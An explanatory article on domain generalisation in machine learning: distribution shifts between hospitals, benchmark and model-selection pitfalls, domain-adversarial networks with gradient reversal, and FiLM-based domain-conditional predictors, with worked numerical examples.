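# Domain-conditional and domain-invariant networks for out-of-distribution generalisation

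## What does it mean to predict on an unseen domain?

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, then using it on a source that contributed nothing to training. Each source is called a domain, and typical examples are hospitals, wildlife cameras and drawing styles. Ordinary training assumes that the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data. That assumption fails between domains, and accuracy usually falls as a result. Researchers have tried two opposite remedies. Domain-invariant models discard information about the source, while domain-conditional models take a description of the source as an extra input.

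The example throughout is a classifier whose input x is a small patch of a microscope slide and whose label y records whether the patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply labelled patches for training, and a fourth, which supplied none, wants to use the classifier. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark collection that includes a similar real task, with 455,954 lymph-node tissue patches, each 96 pixels square, from five hospitals. Hospitals differ in their patients, how they stain slides and how they scan them. Staining probably accounts for most of the variation.

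### How one hospital can differ from another

A domain, in the definition that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) use in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, is a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over inputs and labels, from which a dataset gives independent samples. Two hospitals are therefore different domains if their images differ, if their tumour rates differ, or if the link between image and label differs. The default method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ignores all this. It pools the n patches from the three hospitals and picks the predictor f with the lowest average loss,

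(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction f(xᵢ) is from the true label yᵢ. Since f takes the patch and nothing else, the result is also known as the unconditional model.

How well such a model works at the fourth hospital depends on which part of P(X, Y) changes. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, the fourth hospital might treat older patients and its slides might show more fatty tissue, but a patch with a given appearance is as likely to be tumour there as anywhere else. A perfect estimate of P(Y | X) would need no correction. But trained networks estimate it well only where they had data, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, warn that nothing guarantees performance on kinds of variation missing from the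 training set.

Under label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. Suppose half the patches at the three training hospitals contain tumour, compared with a tenth at the fourth, and some visual pattern is nine times as common in tumour as in healthy tissue. By Bayes' rule, a patch with that pattern has a 90% chance of being tumour at the training hospitals and a 50% chance at the fourth. The correct probability for the same image therefore differs between hospitals, even though they all define tumour the same way. If the fourth hospital's tumour rate is known, say from an epidemiological study, a standard fix is to weight each training example by the ratio of its label's frequency at the new hospital to its frequency in training.

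Accuracy also depends on how common each class is, so a score from a study with one mix of cases may not hold in a clinic with another, as *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) points out. Koh and colleagues avoid this problem in their hospital task by balancing the classes.

The labelling rule itself can also change. P(Y | X) then differs because people at different hospitals would label the same patch differently. For example, the fourth hospital might count a few isolated tumour cells as "tumour" where the other three do not. Most of the literature calls this concept shift; Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift, and mention differences in grading scales and annotator experience as causes. Label shift also alters P(Y | X), as the numbers above show, but the class frequencies fully determine that change, whereas a new rule can alter P(Y | X) in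 any way. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution without assumptions about how the rule changed, and suggest that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

A single real difference between domains can cause more than one kind of shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanners both as a common cause of covariate shift and as a cause of conditional shift, in which P(X | Y) changes. Both can be right, depending on the images a new scanner produces. If they are unfamiliar but unambiguous, P(Y | X) stays the same. If healthy tissue now looks the way tumour looked at the other hospitals, P(Y | X) changes too, even though the anatomy and the pathologists' rule have not changed. Castro and colleagues handle this by treating the image as an imperfect measurement of an unobserved anatomy, and they call changes in the measurement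 acquisition shift.

If the fourth hospital could differ from the other three in any way at all, training on those three would be pointless. Every method therefore has to assume that something stays fixed, and nobody can check that assumption before the model is in use, because there is no data from the fourth hospital.

### Three settings that papers mix

Koh and colleagues write the training data as a weighted mixture of domains, and the test data as another mixture with different weights. Their notation makes it easy to separate three problems whose names people often confuse.

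In domain generalisation, the training data includes nothing from the test domains. No slides from the fourth hospital, not even unlabelled ones, are available during training.

Domain adaptation, in its common unsupervised form, provides more information for training. The fourth hospital sends slides without diagnoses, and the training procedure can compare them with the slides from the other three. The new slides show what the fourth hospital's stain looks like, but the model is then adapted to that hospital alone. A fifth hospital would require another round of collection and training.

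Under subpopulation shift, the test data come from the same three hospitals as the training data, but in different proportions. A hospital that supplied 5% of the training patches might supply 60% of the test cases. The pooled model may always have performed poorly on that hospital without this being visible in its average accuracy, which is why Koh and colleagues typically score this setting by the worst domain and domain generalisation by the average. Some tasks combine the two settings. In one of their satellite-image datasets, the test images come from later years than any in training, but from the same regions of the world.

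Titles and terminology are a poor guide to which problem a paper addresses. *BREEDS* (2020) uses "subpopulation shift" for subpopulations absent from the training data, which Koh and colleagues would count as domain generalisation. Monteiro, Gibert and colleagues (2021) titled their paper *Domain Conditional Predictors for Domain Adaptation*, but their main experiments use no data from the test domain for training or choosing settings. The important difference is how much test-domain data the researchers had, because an accuracy obtained with unlabelled images from that domain is not comparable with one obtained without them.

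### Hide the domain, or supply it

One approach to an unseen domain is to remove information about the domain from the features used for prediction. If the features that a network computes from a patch contain no information about the hospital, the classifier cannot rely on a particular hospital's stain, and the hope is that it will also work on a fourth stain. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which trains a feature extractor against a second classifier that is trained to predict the domain. The opposite approach is to give the predictor information about the domain. Monteiro and colleagues summarise the domain in a vector z and feed it into the network through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a layer that scales and shifts each feature by amounts computed from z. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (2025) builds on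 the same idea for geographic data, where location is often available as metadata. With z as a separate input, a model can in principle give the same patch different predictions at different hospitals, which the label-shift example requires and a predictor without hospital information cannot do. How much this helps at a fourth hospital depends on where its z comes from.

### Testing on a domain held out on purpose

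Researchers imitate an unseen domain by setting aside one they already have. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they might take labelled data from four hospitals, A, B, C and D, train a model on A, B and C, and measure its accuracy on D. They then repeat this from scratch with each of the other hospitals as the test hospital, and usually report the mean of the four accuracies as the main result.

Practitioners must also choose hyperparameters, the settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate or the weight on an adversarial loss, and decide which checkpoint, or saved state of the network, to keep. In ordinary supervised learning, they make both choices using a validation set from the same distribution as the test data. No such set exists when the test domain is unseen, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three substitutes.

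Training-domain validation holds back part of the data from A, B and C, pools the held-back parts, and keeps the model that scores best on them. It takes little extra work, and it makes sense to the extent that D resembles the training hospitals.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is a way to choose hyperparameters within a leave-one-domain-out test, and readers easily confuse the two. With hospital D held out for the test, the researcher trains on A and B and scores on C, repeats this for the other two combinations, and averages the three scores for each hyperparameter setting. The researcher then uses the best setting to train a final model on A, B and C. This procedure mimics the actual task of predicting on an unseen hospital, but each cross-validation model trains on two hospitals instead of three. The method also treats hospitals as draws from a wider population, and three hospitals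 are a very small sample.

Oracle selection chooses a model using labelled data from D itself. Those data are not available in real use, so oracle results give some indication of what a method could reach but little of what a user would get. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit access to one query for each of 20 hyperparameter settings, using only the final checkpoint, so an oracle score can even underestimate what a method could reach. Monteiro and colleagues call models chosen with target data "privileged" and consider them alongside ordinary models to measure the difference in performance.

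The choice among these selection rules can change how methods rank. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a testbed, DomainBed, and used it to compare nine algorithms under the same random search and the same three selection rules. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. On PACS, a dataset of pictures in four styles, ERM beat DANN by 85.7% to 84.6% under training-domain validation. DANN led by 84.0% to 83.3% under cross-validation, and ERM led again with the oracle. The first two gaps are about the size of the standard errors, so the reversal isn't evidence for either method, but it is a good reason to distrust a one-point win in any paper that doesn't state how the settings were chosen.

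Colored MNIST is a starker case. The colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label one way in two of the domains and the opposite way in the third. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every domain. With the third domain held out and models selected by training-domain validation, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1%, far worse than guessing between the two classes. With oracle selection, ERM scored 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. The search had evidently produced IRM models that relied much less on colour, but colour predicts the label very well in the training domains, so validation there rejected those models. The same could happen to any method that gives up some accuracy at familiar hospitals to gain accuracy at unfamiliar ones.

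Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete until its designers specify how to select models. Much of the field has settled on training-domain validation. Two papers from June 2026, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* and *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, follow the DomainBed protocol and select models this way. The first reserves 20% of each source domain for validation.

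### PACS and DomainNet

Two image datasets recur in comparisons of invariant and conditional models. PACS is named after its four domains: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced it, with 9,991 images in seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person) taken from existing photo and sketch collections and Google Images. Earlier benchmarks contained only photographs, and Li and colleagues found that plain deep networks, fine-tuned on all the training domains together, already did about as well on them as specialised methods. They wanted larger gaps between domains and a case where the target data are scarce, as sketches are compared with photos. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) counts 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, so holding out the sketches for testing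 removes almost two fifths of the data from training.

DomainNet is far larger, with 586,575 images in DomainBed's version, six domains (clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos and sketches) and 345 classes. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected most of it by typing a class name and a domain name, such as "aeroplane painting", into image search engines. Twenty annotators then spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results, keeping only the 423,500 of 1.2 million images that two annotators both accepted. The quick drawings came from players of an online game, with 500 for each class. Published totals vary a little, and Peng and colleagues give 569,010 in their comparison of datasets. They built DomainNet for domain adaptation, where unlabelled target images are available during training, but work on domain generalisation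 uses the same images and withholds the target domain.

The held-out domain may not be truly unseen in either dataset. The networks in DomainBed start from weights already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, so the photo domain of PACS is hardly new to them; ERM scores 97.8% there and 79.1% on sketches. The problem is worse for models trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the domains within standard benchmarks are close together, as measured by how unfamiliar one domain is to a model trained on another. CLIP, a model trained on a huge set of captioned web images, also does well on these benchmarks with no further training, possibly because its training data included the benchmark pictures or others much like them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also objected, on practical grounds, that anyone who needed to classify cartoons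 would simply label a few. They suggested tasks closer to a real need, such as those involving different hospitals or self-driving cars in different cities.

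## How does adversarial training remove domain information?

Adversarial training adds a classifier that learns to identify the domain from a network's features, and changes the features so that this classifier does worse. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard version, DANN, for domain adaptation with one labelled source domain and one unlabelled target domain. DANN was motivated by a theoretical bound on the error in the target domain. One term of this bound shrinks as the features of the two domains become harder to tell apart.

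### One training step in DANN

A DANN consists of three networks. The feature extractor turns a patch x into a vector of features h. The label classifier predicts from h whether the patch contains tumour, and the domain classifier predicts from the same h which hospital supplied it. The domain classifier is needed only during training. The other two networks make predictions without it, so a new hospital only has to supply the patch.

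Let u, v and w be the parameters of the feature extractor, the label classifier and the domain classifier. T(u, v) is the task loss, the average loss of the label classifier on labelled patches. D(u, w) is the domain loss, the average loss of the domain classifier on all patches. Training looks for a saddle point of

E(u, v, w) = T(u, v) − α D(u, w),

where u and v minimise E while w maximises it. Because D has a minus sign, maximising E over w makes the domain classifier as accurate as possible. Minimising E over u favours features that support the diagnosis but leave the domain classifier with a large loss. The weight α sets the exchange rate between those two aims.

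With learning rate μ, one step of gradient descent makes these updates:

v ← v − μ ∂T/∂v

w ← w − μ ∂D/∂w

u ← u − μ (∂T/∂u − α ∂D/∂u)

The updates to v and w train two classifiers in the ordinary way. The update to u is unusual because it subtracts the domain gradient. If it added that gradient, as in normal training on two tasks, the hospital would become easier to identify from the features.

Suppose one feature of a patch has a task gradient of 0.2, so that a slight increase in the feature makes the diagnosis worse, and a domain gradient of 0.5. At α = 0.1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. Gradient descent still lowers the feature, which improves the diagnosis, but by a quarter less than it would with the task gradient alone. At α = 1, the combined gradient is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the step raises the feature, which makes the hospital harder to identify but the diagnosis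 worse. The two gradients cancel at α = 0.4, but this threshold differs between features and changes during training, so one cannot simply set α below it.

Deep learning software normally minimises one loss, so the opposing signs require a workaround. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. In the forward pass, it outputs h unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by −α, so the domain gradient of 0.5 reaches the feature extractor as −0.5α, while the domain classifier still receives its normal gradient. No real function behaves this way, since the derivative of the identity function is 1, and Ganin and colleagues call the layer a "pseudo-function". The layer has no parameters to learn and lets standard software make all three updates in a single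 backward pass.

Early in training the domain classifier has learned little and its gradients are mostly noise. Ganin and colleagues therefore raised α gradually from 0 towards 1 in their image experiments, with the schedule

α(p) = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1,

where p is the fraction of training completed. The rise is steep: α reaches 0.1 after 2% of training, 0.4 after about 8.5% and 0.96 after 40%. If the gradients in the example above stayed the same, the domain term would start to reverse the update before a tenth of training was over. The schedule applied only to the feature extractor. The domain classifier trained at full weight throughout, so that it would learn as fast as the label classifier.

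Ganin and colleagues say they did not tune this schedule, yet it is still in use. *Contrast-Informed Augmentation and Domain-Adversarial Training for Adult-to-Neonatal MR Reconstruction Generalization* (2026) uses it unchanged, including the constant 10, to train an MRI reconstruction network intended to generalise from adults to newborns.

Ganin and colleagues used a toy problem to show what adversarial training does to a network. The source domain was two interlocking crescents of labelled points, and the target was the same shapes rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points well but misclassified some of the rotated points, and most of its hidden units roughly captured the angle of rotation. DANN had no such units and classified both sets perfectly. However, it trained on the unlabelled target points, which domain generalisation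 does not allow.

### From two domains to many

With three training hospitals instead of a source and a target, the domain classifier outputs three probabilities, one for each hospital. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, worked out what ideal training would achieve in this case. For fixed features, the best possible domain classifier gives hospital m the probability

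Pₘ(h) / (P₁(h) + P₂(h) + P₃(h)),

where Pₘ(h) is the density of feature vector h at hospital m. The features that make this best classifier do as badly as possible are those whose distribution is identical at all three hospitals. It can then do no better than answer one third for each, with an average loss of log 3, or about 1.10.

The fourth hospital plays no part in this result, and its stain may still produce features unlike any from the other three.

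Researchers have also handled multiple domains in other ways. *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (2019) uses several domain classifiers, each of which separates one domain from all the rest. *Multiple Source Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2017) extends DANN to several labelled sources but still requires unlabelled images from the target. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) still uses the original design for domain generalisation. It treats each drilling well as a domain and uses a gradient reversal layer to align the features of all the training wells, in order to predict a vibration index at new wells.

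When domains differ in size, the largest can dominate the domain loss. *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026), which adapts an elbow fracture classifier to one institution's X-rays, corrects this by reweighting each image's domain loss according to the size of its dataset.

### Alternating updates and confusion losses

The quality of the reversed gradient depends on the domain classifier that produces it. With gradient reversal, the domain classifier gets one update for each update of the feature extractor, and may fall behind as the features change. Alternating updates instead train the domain classifier while the features are fixed, then train the feature extractor while the domain classifier is fixed. The domain classifier can take several steps in each round; Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a hyperparameter search to choose between one and eight. *Enlarging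 Discriminative Power by Adding an Extra Class in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) replaces gradient reversal with alternation because alternation is "probably more stable".

A very accurate domain classifier causes a different problem. Suppose there are two hospitals and the domain classifier gives the correct one a probability of 99%. The gradient of its loss with respect to the score that it converts into that probability has a size of only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Reversing the gradient doesn't make it any larger, so the feature extractor receives almost no signal when its features reveal the hospital most clearly. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng et al., 2017) notes that this can happen early in training, when the domain classifier learns quickly.

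One remedy, borrowed from generative adversarial networks, is to update the feature extractor with the domain labels swapped. This produces strong gradients, but it favours features that make the domain classifier wrong, when the aim is to make it uncertain. If the features of both domains can change, the domain classifier can flip its predictions in turn, and training oscillates. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues avoid this by freezing the source feature extractor and training a separate one for the target domain. This requires target images, so it cannot be applied directly to an unseen hospital.

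The uniform confusion loss deals with both the weak gradient and the oscillation. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, update the features so that the domain classifier's output moves towards equal probabilities for all domains. With C domains and predicted probabilities q₁ to q_C, the loss for one patch is

−(1/C) (log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log q_C).

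In the example with two hospitals and a 99% prediction, the gradient's size is now 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 instead of 0.01. It falls to zero when the prediction reaches 50%, so training the features does not push the domain classifier past uncertainty into error. The domain classifier keeps its ordinary loss. Because the two networks no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues train them alternately. They gave the confusion loss a weight of 0.01, a hundredth of the final weight in Ganin's schedule, though weights on different losses are not strictly comparable.

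*Discriminator-free adversarial domain adaptation for robust speech classification* (2026) proposes the more drastic option of removing the separate domain classifier. According to the paper, DANN is sensitive to the schedule for α and to the relative capacities of the feature extractor and domain classifier, so adaptation can do more harm than good.

### Matching features within each class

Better gradients do not help if the hospitals have different tumour rates. Suppose half the patches at one hospital and a tenth at another contain tumour, and the features record only the correct diagnosis. A domain classifier that sees equal numbers of patches from both can assign every tumour patch to the first hospital and every healthy patch to the second, and be right 70% of the time. To bring this down to 50%, DANN has to remove diagnostic information from the features, even though they contain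 no information about the stain.

Li and colleagues designed class-conditional DANN, or C-DANN, to remove this pressure. One domain classifier receives only tumour patches and another receives only healthy ones, and training makes the hospitals hard to distinguish within each group. Because all patches in a group have the same class, the tumour rate cannot help these classifiers identify the hospital. A third domain classifier receives all the patches, weighted as if both classes were equally common at every hospital. At the hospital where a tenth of patches contain tumour, a tumour patch has a weight of 5 and a healthy patch a weight of about 0.56. Li and colleagues added this classifier because a rare class supplies little data to its own domain classifier, which may then overfit.

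C-DANN needs more domain classifiers as the number of classes grows. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) describes it as using one domain classifier per class and one more for the weighted data. That makes three for the two classes of the tumour task and 346 for the 345 classes of DomainNet. C-DANN also needs class labels in every domain that it matches. These labels are available in domain generalisation, but in unsupervised adaptation the target domain has none.

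C-DANN does not solve the problem of an unknown tumour rate at the fourth hospital. Li and colleagues balance the classes during training, so even if the distribution of features within each class matches perfectly at the new hospital, the joint distribution of features and labels matches only if the classes are balanced there too. They argue that this matters little when the features make the label nearly certain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) cites several papers showing that class-conditional matching works better than matching overall distributions when label frequencies vary, but argues that class-conditional matching is not sufficient for unseen domains.

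The 2026 MRI work balances its domains differently, using original image slices as one domain and artificially altered versions of the same slices as the other. Each training batch contains both versions of a slice. Since every slice appears once in each domain, anatomy is distributed identically in both, and the domain classifier can tell them apart only by the effects of the alteration. The method therefore depends on how closely the artificial changes resemble the differences between adult and newborn scans.

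Even with equal class frequencies, matching overall distributions can align the wrong classes. Tumour patches from one hospital might end up with the same features as healthy patches from another, and the domain classifier would still be at chance. Tzeng and colleagues warned about this in 2015 and added a loss that uses a few labelled target examples. In domain generalisation, the task loss penalises such a mix-up at the training hospitals but not at the fourth, which provides no labels. *Joint Contrastive-Adversarial Representation Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) raises a related concern that suppressing variation between domains can distort feature structure that is useful for the task.

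### What a confused domain classifier proves

When the domain classifier's accuracy falls to chance, the features may still contain information about the domain. Chance accuracy shows only that this particular classifier, at this point in its training, cannot predict the domain from them.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether information remains when the adversarial classifier performs at chance. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and used gradient reversal to hide whether each tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, a proxy for the author's race. The adversarial classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, where chance was 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture and on the same data, to recover the attribute. Its accuracy was 56.0%, and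 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, a new classifier reached 63.1%, compared with 71.5% for a network without adversarial training, so the method removed some of the information but left more than half of the advantage over chance.

Fresh classifiers also succeeded on the data used for adversarial training, so overfitting does not explain the gap. A plausible explanation is that the adversarial classifier has to adjust to features that change at every step, while a fresh classifier trains on fixed features. Stronger adversaries helped only partly. Elazar and Goldberg tried hidden layers of up to 8,000 units, larger values of α and several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the recovery rate on the sentiment task from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train, and no setting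 was best for every task.

Adversarial training also leaves some domain information in image features. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) used it to hide whether a picture was in colour or greyscale. A newly trained linear classifier could tell the two apart with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it. They took the drop as confirmation that the training had worked, but 78.2% is still far above the 50% that invariant features would give. Their plots of the features also show less distinct boundaries between object classes after adversarial training.

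To evaluate DANN, Ganin and colleagues trained new linear classifiers to identify the domain from the finished features. They took the lowest error ε on held-out examples and computed the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier is at chance and 2 when it is perfect. On product reviews, the distance was lower for DANN's features than for those of an ordinary network. By the same formula, the accuracies Wang and colleagues report correspond to a fall in the distance from 1.96 to about 1.13.

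A linear test can miss information that a more flexible classifier would find, and DANN's domain classifier can have the same limitation. Ganin and colleagues point out that their theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be able to represent every function that the label classifier can. Otherwise the label classifier could rely on differences between hospitals that the domain classifier is too simple to detect. If a fresh classifier can predict the hospital from the features, that is strong evidence that information about the hospital remains, although it doesn't show that the label classifier uses it. If the fresh classifier fails, that is weaker evidence of invariance, particularly if the classifier is small, and it isn't evidence about features from a hospital outside the training set.

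Some methods, such as IRM from the Colored MNIST comparison, pursue invariance without a domain classifier. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains, and MMD penalises the distance between the domains' average features after a kernel maps them into a richer space. Both replace the classifier, which has to keep training as the features change, with a formula computed from each batch. The differences they can detect depend on that formula. CORAL, for instance, cannot distinguish two hospitals whose features differ but have the same mean and covariance.

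## How does a conditioning layer use domain information?

A conditioning layer takes z, a vector that describes a patch's hospital, and uses it to change how the network processes the patch. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) does this with one multiplication and one addition per feature. Adversarial training, CORAL and MMD are instead designed to make the patch's features independent of its hospital.

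### Scaling and shifting features

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, designed the layer for answering questions about pictures. One network processes the question, and its output adjusts a second network that processes the picture. If feature c has the value h_c, the layer computes

FiLM(h_c) = γ_c h_c + β_c,

where the scale γ_c and the offset β_c both depend on z. (This is an affine function, so "linear" is a slight misnomer, as *Feature-wise transformations* (2018) admits.)

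Suppose a network has three features that respond to crowded nuclei, pink tint and fine texture, and a patch gives them the values (2, −1, 0.5). The hospital's z produces scales (1.5, 0, 1) and offsets (0, 0.3, −0.5). The layer's output is then

(1.5 × 2 + 0, 0 × (−1) + 0.3, 1 × 0.5 − 0.5) = (3, 0.3, 0).

The value for crowded nuclei is now 1.5 times as large. Pink tint is 0.3 for every patch from this hospital, so later layers can't use it to tell those patches apart. The texture value has dropped by 0.5. If the next step is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, only texture values that were above 0.5 before the drop stay positive, so the offset works as a threshold. A negative scale would reverse the order of a feature's values, so that the highest became the lowest.

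A pink tint might be a useful sign of tumour under one hospital's stain and meaningless under another's. A network conditioned on z can use the tint at the first hospital and switch it off at the second.

In a convolutional network, each feature is a map of values across the image, and FiLM applies the same scale and offset at every position in that map. This suits staining, which affects a whole patch, but not a shadow in one corner. *Attention Beats Concatenation for Conditioning Neural Fields* (2022) lists position-dependent conditioning as one advantage of attention over FiLM.

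The scales and offsets usually come from linear maps of z. With C features and a z of length d, the maps have 2C outputs, each with d weights and a bias, for a total of 2C(d + 1) parameters. For C = 256 and d = 64, that is 33,280 parameters, compared with 589,824 weights in an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution between two layers of 256 features. The number of FiLM parameters doesn't depend on image size.

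Perez and colleagues measured how much the scales and offsets each contribute, using questions about synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Their best design answered 97.4% of the questions correctly. Training with offsets alone gave 95.9%, and with scales alone 96.9%, so either is nearly sufficient. But the model trained with both relied mostly on its scales: replacing its offsets with their training average lowered accuracy by 1.0 percentage point, while doing the same to its scales lowered it by 65.4. Restricting the scales to between 0 and 1 gave 95.9%, no better than having no scales, which suggests that amplifying and reversing features matters as well as suppressing them. A model with a single FiLM layer, in the first of its four blocks, still reached 97.3%.

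These numbers come from a task that requires the conditioning input. Without FiLM layers, the network did not receive the question, and accuracy fell to 21.4%. A hospital's identity matters much less for diagnosis, because most patches have the same correct label whichever hospital they come from.

### A second network that supplies z

Monteiro and colleagues applied FiLM to domain generalisation by computing z from the image itself. Their domain-conditional predictor has two networks. The domain network predicts which training hospital supplied a patch, and the output of one of its inner layers serves as z. The task network predicts the diagnosis from the same patch and z.

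In the main experiments the task network is a ResNet-50, a standard image network whose layers form four successive groups of blocks, with a FiLM layer after each group. FiLM layer k turns its input hₖ into

(Aₖ z + aₖ) ⊙ hₖ + (Bₖ z + bₖ),

where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, and the matrices Aₖ and Bₖ and vectors aₖ and bₖ are learned. All four layers use the same z but have their own parameters. The four groups output 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 features, so with a z of length 64 the FiLM layers would add 2 × 3,840 × 65 = 499,200 parameters, about 2% of a ResNet-50.

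The domain network accounts for most of the added computation. In a pilot experiment on handwritten digits, it needed only one convolutional layer and a linear output layer. For the larger benchmarks, Monteiro and colleagues describe computing z as relatively compute-intensive and suggest shrinking the domain network or doing without it. One of their baselines to control for model size consists of two ResNet-50s side by side.

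One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of patches with their diagnoses and hospital labels.
2. Run the domain network on the patches to get hospital probabilities and a z for each patch.
3. Run the task network on the patches and their z vectors to get diagnosis probabilities.
4. Compute the joint loss and update both networks to reduce it.

The joint loss is

L = (1 − λ) L_task + λ L_domain + ω Ω,

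where L_task is the cross-entropy loss for the diagnosis, L_domain is the same loss for the hospital, and Ω is a penalty on the FiLM layers. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Every term has a plus sign, whereas DANN's objective subtracts the domain loss, so here both networks minimise the same quantity and no part of the model trains against another.

The task loss also affects z because its gradient passes through the FiLM layers into the domain network. As a result, z can hold anything about the patch that helps with the diagnosis, not only its hospital. Setting λ to 0 removes the domain labels and leaves a self-modulated model, which learns z from the task loss alone. Monteiro and colleagues set λ to 0.05 on PACS but only 0.00003 on DomainNet, where the domain labels probably had little influence on z.

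### Keeping FiLM near the identity

Monteiro and colleagues added the penalty Ω because they found that the FiLM layers' extra capacity could lead to overfitting. Ω is the mean squared difference between each FiLM layer's input and output, averaged over the layers. In the earlier example, the three features changed by 1, 1.3 and −0.5, so the penalty is the mean of 1, 1.69 and 0.25, which is 0.98.

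The penalty is zero if every scale is 1 and every offset is 0. Each FiLM layer is then the identity map, and the task network is an ordinary ResNet-50 that does not use z. In principle, ω therefore controls how far the model can differ from the unconditional one. Because the penalty applies to outputs, doubling a feature increases the penalty more if the feature usually has large values.

The chosen weights were only 10⁻¹⁰ on PACS and 9 × 10⁻⁹ on DomainNet. With the PACS weight, the example above would add about 10⁻¹⁰ to the loss. Monteiro and colleagues report that some regularisation consistently improved generalisation, but a term this small seems unlikely to restrain the FiLM layers unless they changed the features enormously.

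Perez and colleagues used the identity map only as a starting point. Their network outputs the difference between each scale and 1, so the scales are close to 1 when training begins. If they began near 0, the layer would suppress most of its input and the gradients with it. Starting near 1 made no significant difference on the picture questions.

### Other ways to condition a network

FiLM is one of several ways to make a layer depend on the domain. The table compares them for a layer with C = 256 features, a z of length d = 64, D = 3 training hospitals and K = 2 classes. The hypernetwork in the last row generates a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs.

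| Mechanism | What can differ between domains | Parameters | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Offset of each feature | Cd | 16,384 |
| FiLM | Scale and offset of each feature | 2C(d + 1) | 33,280 |
| Domain-specific normalisation | Scale and offset of each feature | 2CD | 1,536 |
| Separate output heads | The whole final classifier | KD(C + 1) | 1,542 |
| Hypernetwork | Every weight and bias in a layer | C(C + 1)(d + 1) | 4,276,480 |

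**Concatenation** appends z to the features before they enter a layer. The layer's weight matrix then splits into a part W for the features h and a part V for z, and its output is

W h + (V z + b).

The bracketed term depends only on z, so it is an offset. Perez and colleagues point out that concatenation is therefore equivalent to FiLM with every scale fixed at 1.

An offset is enough to correct for label shift. In the earlier example, where the same pattern meant a 90% chance of tumour at the training hospitals and 50% at the fourth, the correction is to subtract log 9, about 2.2, from the network's log-odds of tumour for every patch. A different stain may require changing how much weight a feature gets, which an offset can't do in a single linear layer. In deeper networks an offset can partly do this, because a large negative offset before a ReLU switches a feature off.

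Where z enters the network also matters. *Feature-wise transformations* notes that if z enters only at the input, the network may have to carry it unchanged through many layers to the layer that uses it. Appending z to every layer avoids this but wastes weights in convolutional networks, because a 3 × 3 filter has nine weights for each entry of z, while a direct offset needs only one.

**Domain-specific normalisation** adapts a layer that many networks already have. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean over a batch, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. *Domain-Specific Batch Normalization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives each domain its own mean, variance, scale and offset, and shares all other weights. At test time the stored mean μ and standard deviation σ are constants, so for one domain the layer computes

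γ (h − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ) h + (β − γμ/σ).

This has the same form as FiLM, but the numbers come from a lookup table with one entry per domain. Including the means and variances, the table holds 4C numbers per domain (1,024 in this example), so it is smaller than FiLM's linear maps for up to 32 domains.

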